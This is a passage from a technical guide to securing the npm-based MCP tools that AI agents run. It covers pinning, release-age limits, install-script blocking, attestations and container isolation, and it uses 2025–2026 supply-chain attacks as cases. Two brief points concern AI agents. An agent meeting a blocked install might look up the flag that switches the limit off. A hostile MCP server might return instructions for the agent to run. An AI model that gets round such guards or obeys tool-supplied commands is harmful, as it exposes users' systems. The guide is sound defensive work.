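Git also rejects files that contain traces of the known SHA-1 collision attacks. Its default SHA-1 implementation has done this since version 2.13, released in 2017, and GitHub added the same check to its servers that year. An attacker would need a new method that leaves different traces.

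The lasting solution is SHA-256, which has no published collisions. Git has supported it since version 2.29, released in 2020, and Git's developers have chosen it as the default for new repositories from version 3.0. Existing repositories will take longer to switch because hosting services and other tools must also support the new format. Collisions are a minor concern for somebody choosing how to run an agent's tools today, because an attacker can put a hostile commit in a fork with almost no effort.

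Ginesin found that an attacker can rewrite a commit's signature in a different form that still passes verification (reported in The Hacker News, 2026). The signature is part of the commit's text, so the commit gets a new hash even though its files are the same.

This does not affect people who pin a hash, because the hash still selects the code they chose. But it can defeat a blocklist: if a guard refuses a known hostile commit by its hash, the attacker may be able to offer the same code under another one. This is one more reason for guards to allow reviewed commits instead of listing bad ones. The paper recommends that hosting services convert signatures to a standard form before trusting them.

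### Stale pins and mcp-remote

Pinning a tool also keeps any vulnerabilities in the pinned version. For example, CVE-2025-6514, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, affected mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. When a remote MCP server requires a login, it sends the address of the login page, and these versions opened that address without checking it properly. On Windows, a hostile server could put a command in the address and the user's machine would run it. On macOS and Linux, the server could start programs but had less control over what they did.

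The vulnerability in `mcp-remote` was accidental, and a careful reviewer could have missed it. A configuration pinned to `mcp-remote@0.1.15`, or to a commit hash from that time, would still be vulnerable today. The maintainer released version 0.1.16, which fixed the vulnerability, on 17 June 2025. A user who had not specified a version would normally have received the fix the next time the application started.

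People who had pinned a version had a harder time knowing when to update. The security company JFrog, which found the flaw, published the details on 9 July, about three weeks after the fix. During those weeks, anyone who updated only in response to public warnings had no reason to change the pin.

Updating pins regularly limits the delay in getting fixes. If a team updates its pins every 30 days and fixes are released at random times, a fix is installed an average of 15 days after its release. An attacker needs the user to connect to a hostile server during that delay, so the risk is much higher for someone who tries many unfamiliar servers than for someone who uses only their company's own.

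The check for a stale pin is to compare it regularly with a database of known vulnerabilities. In a project with a lockfile, `npm audit` does this for the whole tree. A line in an agent's configuration file gets no such check unless a scanner reads it. Commit hashes need extra work, because these databases normally list affected version numbers and somebody has to find out which release the commit belongs to. When a correction appears, the team can read what changed before it moves the pin:

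```
npm diff --diff=mcp-remote@0.1.15 --diff=mcp-remote@0.1.16
```

Emergency pins are especially easy to forget. During the TanStack attack, the maintainers told users to pin versions from before 19:00 UTC on 11 May. For most of the affected packages, the last good version was from 15 March. This was sound advice at the time, but anyone who left the pin in place would have missed every later correction. A note beside the pin giving the reason and a review date makes the pin less likely to be forgotten.

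## What waiting periods, script blocking, attestations and isolation add

A release-age limit is the most useful addition to a pinned command, because it also covers dependencies that the pin doesn't fix to a version. A one-day limit would have kept out the malicious npm releases of 2026 that were removed within hours, but not malware that goes unnoticed for a week. Blocking install scripts stops code from running during installation, but a package runner starts the package's main program immediately afterwards.

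A provenance attestation is a signed record of the repository and build process that produced a package, but ten malicious versions of one npm package had valid attestations in August 2026. Isolation limits what a malicious tool can reach, but it can't protect the data and accounts the tool needs.

### Current defaults

| | npm 12 | pnpm 12 | Bun 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default release-age limit | None | One day | None confirmed |
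| Does a limit apply to the package runner? | Yes, once the user sets one | Yes | Unclear |
| Install scripts of dependencies in ordinary installs | Off | Off | Off, except for a built-in list |
| Install scripts through the package runner | Off | On for the requested package, off for its dependencies | Off, except for a built-in list |
| Attestation check during installation | None | Optional, through `trustPolicy` | None documented |

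npm 12 did not introduce a default waiting period, although mcollina (2026), in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, expected in April 2026 that it would, as pnpm 11 had just done. The defaults that GitHub announced in July cover install scripts, Git sources and web addresses. npm's waiting-period setting, `min-release-age`, is off unless the user turns it on (blog.stephane-robert.info).

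Release-age limits apply to npx, although a reader's comment under mcollina's guide claims that npx and bunx ignore them. Sanjays2402, in *fix(libnpmexec): honor min-release-age-exclude in npx*, shows npx rejecting a package newer than a three-day limit. The bug was that npx also rejected packages the user had exempted, and the proposed fix was still open in July 2026.

The comment may be right about bunx. It cites an open bug report, and Bun documents only that bunx reads the user's global settings file, not that it enforces a limit set there. In May 2026, robobun (2026), an automated contributor to Bun, proposed a default two-day waiting period for new projects, behind a switch. Bun released version 1.4.1 in September (jarred, 2026, *Bun v1.4.1*), but it is unclear whether Bun has turned the default on.

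pnpm's one-day default has a weakness too. According to the release notes in *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, strict enforcement starts only when the user sets a limit explicitly. The looser mode appears to record a release that is too new as an exception instead of stopping. Writing `minimumReleaseAge: 1440` into the settings repeats the default value but switches strict enforcement on.

The waiting period is also set in different units, days in npm and minutes in pnpm, so a one-day wait is 1 in npm and 1440 in pnpm. Copying pnpm's 1440 into npm's settings sets a wait of almost four years, and copying npm's 1 into pnpm's settings sets a wait of one minute.

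### How a release-age limit works

The package manager compares each release's publication time with a cutoff:

```
cutoff  = current time - limit
allowed = publication time is at or before the cutoff
```

Suppose the waiting period is one day and an attacker publishes a malicious version 2.0.10 of a library on Tuesday at 09:00. At noon that day, npm only considers versions published by Monday noon, so it skips 2.0.10 and installs 2.0.9. If someone requests exactly 2.0.10, npm can't substitute an older version and stops with an `ETARGET` error. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* explains that npm converts the number of days into its existing `before` setting, which restricts the whole dependency tree.

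A waiting period therefore also protects a pinned tool that runs in a fresh container and installs the newest library version at each start. With a one-day wait, npm can't install a malicious version that the registry removes three hours after publication, however often the container starts.

The limit works only if somebody removes the hostile release before the wait ends. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.16*, introduced pnpm's setting by claiming that registries usually remove hostile versions within an hour. That estimate was optimistic for the larger attacks of 2026, but a one-day wait still leaves a wide margin.

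| Attack | How long users could install the hostile code | One-day limit | Seven-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August 2026 | About 3 hours | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Tensorlake SDK, October 2026 | Less than a day | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Up to about 8 days | Too short | Too short by about a day |
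| The function-color campaign | About 2 years before anyone noticed | Too short | Too short |

The axios attacker published a harmless version of the added dependency before the malicious one, but this would not have got around a minimum-age limit, because the limit applies to the age of each release, not the age of the package.

A limit can also have no effect when a project installs from a lockfile, because the lockfile already names the versions. A lockfile that an agent created an hour ago without a limit may list a release from this morning. Since version 11.1.3, `pnpm install` checks every entry in the lockfile against the limit before it downloads anything, according to the release notes copied in flipdot's *chore(deps): update pnpm to v11*. `npm ci` does not seem to make this check, so an npm project needs the limit in place when someone creates or updates the lockfile.

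### Slow malware and urgent fixes

An attacker who knows about waiting periods can write malware that does nothing for a week. The code is still visible during that time, so scanners that read new releases can flag it before it acts. But StepSecurity discovered the axios attack through its network connections, and that kind of monitoring would have missed a program that made none for a week. A longer waiting period helps only if somebody examines the release during the wait.

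Evidence from 2026 suggests that attacks would still be discovered if everybody waited to install new releases, because security firms examine releases within minutes whether or not ordinary users install them. But those firms look for known signs, so a quiet change like the one in postmark-mcp might be found only if a user notices it.

Waiting periods also delay security fixes. For mcp-remote, a one-day wait would have done little harm, because the fix appeared three weeks before the vulnerability's details became public. The delay matters more when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability on the day the fix is released. According to npm's changelog, npm 12 warns the user when the waiting period blocks a security update that `npm audit fix` would otherwise install.

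The usual way to install an urgent update during a waiting period is to make an exception. Another reader of mcollina's guide gives the command for a single update, `npm i --min-release-age 0 package@version`. npm and pnpm also accept lists of exempt packages, which companies use for their own software. Permanently exempting a package by name also exempts any later hostile release of it. Yarn, another package manager, can exempt one exact version, which is safer.

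Limits cause some inconvenience even when nothing is wrong. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes updates that Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, proposed before pnpm's one-day waiting period had ended, so their automated checks failed until it did. Giving Dependabot the same waiting period as pnpm avoids most of these failures.

An agent that hits the same failure may be misled by npm's error message, which suggests that the requested version probably doesn't exist. The agent could then pick another version or look up the flag that switches the limit off. A guard should require separate approval for `--min-release-age=0`, as it should for `--allow-git=all`.

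### What blocking install scripts prevents

npm 12 did ship with install scripts disabled by default. GitHub's July announcement describes dependencies' `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts as off unless the user allows them, and the changelog records the same change. pnpm had done this 18 months earlier. Machines that still have npm 11 run the scripts as before.

There is good evidence that blocking install scripts matters for ordinary installs. According to Socket, almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation, before any application loaded the code.

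With a package runner, an attacker doesn't need an install script, because the same command also starts the package's main program. Suppose an attacker publishes this package.json:

```json
{
  "name": "some-tool",
  "version": "1.4.3",
  "scripts": { "preinstall": "node steal.js" },
  "bin": { "some-tool": "cli.js" }
}
```

npm 12 skips the `preinstall` line. If the attacker also adds `require("./steal.js")` to the top of `cli.js`, npx runs the same program a moment later with the same permissions. No setting for install scripts can prevent this, because running `cli.js` is what the user asked for.

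Script blocking still protects npx users from a hostile dependency that the tool never loads. Axios never loaded the malicious package added to it, so the attacker relied on that package's install script. An attacker who expects script blocking can get around it by also changing a file in axios.

npm's exceptions are less precise for npx than for projects. In a project, `npm install-scripts approve` normally records the exact version that the user reviewed, so a later release needs a new approval. According to npm, an npx command has no project file in which to store this, and the user passes a list such as `--allow-scripts=canvas,sharp` or saves it in the user settings. Those examples contain no versions, so a saved list probably approves future releases too.

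pnpm dlx is the most permissive of the runners here, since it runs the requested package's own install scripts. pnpm documents a way to refuse them, by putting an exclamation mark before the name: `pnx --allow-build=!some-tool some-tool`. As with npx, this does not stop the main program.

Packages can also run code through node-gyp, a program that compiles add-ons written in languages such as C++. If a package contains a binding.gyp file, older versions of npm start node-gyp automatically, and instructions in the file can execute commands. SafeDep claims that this works even with install scripts disabled, but according to GitHub, npm 12 blocks these automatic builds by default. Bun also blocks them by default.

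### Ten hostile releases with valid attestations

An attestation is a signed record that contains the digest of a package file and identifies the repository, commit and workflow that produced the file. Anyone can use the signature to detect a later change to the record. Many projects create attestations through Trusted Publishing, in which npm gives a project's release workflow a credential that expires within minutes. The maintainers therefore don't have to store a long-lived token that an attacker could steal.

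OpenAPI React Query Codegen, which generates code for web applications, had about 671,000 downloads a month. On 28 August 2026 an attacker published ten hostile versions in about 20 minutes without stealing any password or token. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) traces the attack to the project's release workflow, which started whenever anybody wrote "npm publish" in a comment on a pull request. It worked as follows:

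1. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork and added the comment.
2. The workflow downloaded the fork's code and ran `pnpm install`.
3. That command ran the fork's `preinstall` script. pnpm blocks such scripts in dependencies, but here the hostile script belonged to the project that pnpm was installing.
4. The workflow had permission to request an identity token from GitHub. The script used it to get a publishing credential from npm.
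5. The attacker published new versions under the package's real name.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten versions had valid provenance. The signatures were correct because the project's own workflow had obtained the credential. A user who checked that the attestation named the official repository would have found nothing wrong.

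The named commit would probably have looked harmless too, because GitHub associates a workflow started by a comment with the newest commit on the default branch, not with the pull request. Comparing the package with that commit would have exposed the attack, since the eight versions with a payload included a program of several megabytes that was not in the repository. The other two versions were test runs.

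Aikido's Eriksen reported the attack publicly 18 minutes after the first release. The attacker then published five more versions, the first 45 seconds later, and the registry offered malicious versions until about 23:11 UTC. Projects with a range such as `^3.0.0` could have installed one during those three hours. An exact pin on 3.0.2, the last clean release, was safe, and so was a one-day waiting period.

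The maintainer removed the comment trigger that evening. Staged publishing, a newer npm feature, could have stopped the attack at a later point. GitHub says the feature holds a new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it. If the project had allowed its workflow only to queue releases, the attacker would still have needed that approval.

### Trusted Publishing and abandoned repository names

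In October 2026, Help Net Security reported that Bloom Security had found more than 1,500 npm packages that strangers could take over through Trusted Publishing. npm had recorded each trusted repository by name, such as `owner/some-tool`. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. Anyone could then create a repository with that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and receive permission to publish the package.

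GitHub's identity tokens already contained a permanent number for each repository. A new repository with the same name gets a different number, but npm did not check the number. Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on its own packages, publishing a release with a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository.

If the project has moved to a new name, users can expose the attack by comparing the attestation with the project's current repository. Comparing it with attestations from earlier releases is less reliable, because those may contain the old name that the attacker has registered.

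GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new Trusted Publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether the fix also covers configurations that projects used before the change. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw. Bloom says that npm's equivalent system for GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

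Together, the 1,500 packages had more than a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were small. Bloom has not published their names, but maintainers can run `npm trust list` to check which repositories are allowed to publish their packages.

An attestation proves that a particular build workflow, running for a particular repository, obtained a signature for a particular file. It does not prove that the maintainers wanted the release, that anyone reviewed the commit, or that the code is harmless. It helps against a thief who steals an ordinary publishing token and uploads a package from another computer, because that upload can't carry the project's usual attestation.

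Someone still has to notice the missing record, but pnpm can automate the check. With `trustPolicy` set to `no-downgrade`, it refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than the package's earlier releases, including under `pnpm dlx`. The policy would have accepted the hostile OpenAPI releases because their evidence was as strong as that of earlier releases.

### Limits on files, credentials and network access

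Isolation assumes that a hostile tool may run and tries to limit the damage. It has three main parts:

- **Files.** The tool gets only the folders it needs, preferably without permission to change them. In a container with one read-only folder of documents, the Tensorlake malware would have found few keys to steal and no repository to write to.
- **Credentials.** The tool starts without the user's environment variables. If it needs a key, it gets one that works only for its own task and expires soon.
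- **Network access.** A tool that works on local files needs no connection. For other tools, a firewall or proxy can allow only the addresses they use. This would have blocked the axios malware's connection to an unfamiliar server.

These judgements are based on what the malware did, not on tests of the hostile releases in different sandboxes. A flaw in the container software could also let a program escape.

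npx makes isolation harder because it downloads and runs the tool in one step. A container that runs `npx -y some-tool` needs a connection to the registry, and the tool then inherits that connection. Installing the tool first and running it later in a separate container lets the user remove the network access before the tool's code starts.

Isolation helps much less when a tool needs real credentials. postmark-mcp needed a key for sending email and a connection to Postmark, and it sent its blind copies through that same service. A network rule that allowed only Postmark would not have blocked them. An expiring key would also have let the copies through for as long as the user could send email with it.

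A narrower key can still reduce the damage. If a tool only needs to read one code repository, a key limited to reading that repository prevents a hostile version of the tool from changing files or reaching other projects. The hostile version can, however, copy the repository's contents wherever the network rules allow.

An isolated MCP server can also cause harm through its answers. The agent reads them outside the container, where it may have access to a shell and the user's files. A hostile server could return instructions to run another command, so the guard on the agent's own commands is still necessary.

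### A worked setup

This example uses an MCP server, `some-tool` 1.4.2, that searches a folder of documents and needs no internet connection. A developer first creates a small project for it:

```
mkdir agent-tools && cd agent-tools
npm init -y
npm install --ignore-scripts --save-exact --min-release-age=7 some-tool@1.4.2
```

The last command downloads the tool and its dependencies without running any of their code, and it rejects releases less than a week old. The developer then checks that the package name matches the one in the official project, reads the tool's code, looks through the dependencies in package-lock.json, and runs `npm audit` and `npm audit signatures`. `npm audit signatures` checks the registry's signatures and any attestations. If the results are acceptable, the developer commits package.json and package-lock.json to the team's repository.

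The team then builds a container image from those two files:

```
FROM node:24@sha256:<digest of the reviewed base image>
WORKDIR /tools
COPY package.json package-lock.json ./
RUN npm ci --ignore-scripts
USER node
ENTRYPOINT ["/tools/node_modules/.bin/some-tool"]
```

The `--ignore-scripts` flag is there because the base image may contain a version of npm older than 12. A tool that needs a compiled add-on will not work with this flag. In that case the team should use npm 12 without the flag and approve the one script it has reviewed.

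The agent's configuration starts the finished image:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "some-tool": {
      "command": "docker",
      "args": [
        "run", "--rm", "-i", "--pull=never",
        "--network=none", "--read-only", "--cap-drop=ALL",
        "--mount", "type=bind,src=/home/ana/documents,dst=/data,readonly",
        "<image ID>"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Nothing in this command contacts a registry. `--pull=never` stops Docker from downloading an image, and the image ID is a digest, so a later build can't replace the reviewed one. The server communicates with the agent through standard input and output, which work without a network. The server can read the documents folder but not the rest of the user's files.

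Someone who can't use containers can point the configuration at the full path of `node_modules/.bin/some-tool`. This doesn't isolate the tool, but it is safer than `npx --no some-tool`, which may still run an unreviewed copy from the npx cache if the agent application starts in another folder.

Every update goes through a proposed change to the repository:

```
npm install --ignore-scripts --save-exact --min-release-age=7 some-tool@1.4.3
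npm diff --diff=some-tool@1.4.2 --diff=some-tool@1.4.3
git diff package-lock.json
```

The reviewer reads the tool's changes and runs `npm diff` for each dependency whose version changed in the lockfile. An agent can prepare the update, but it should not be able to approve the update or edit the configuration that starts the container. After approval, the team builds a new image and puts its ID in the configuration.

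For an urgent security fix, the reviewer can set `--min-release-age=0` for one installation. This also lifts the limit for any new dependency version npm selects, so the reviewer has to check the age of every changed lockfile entry.
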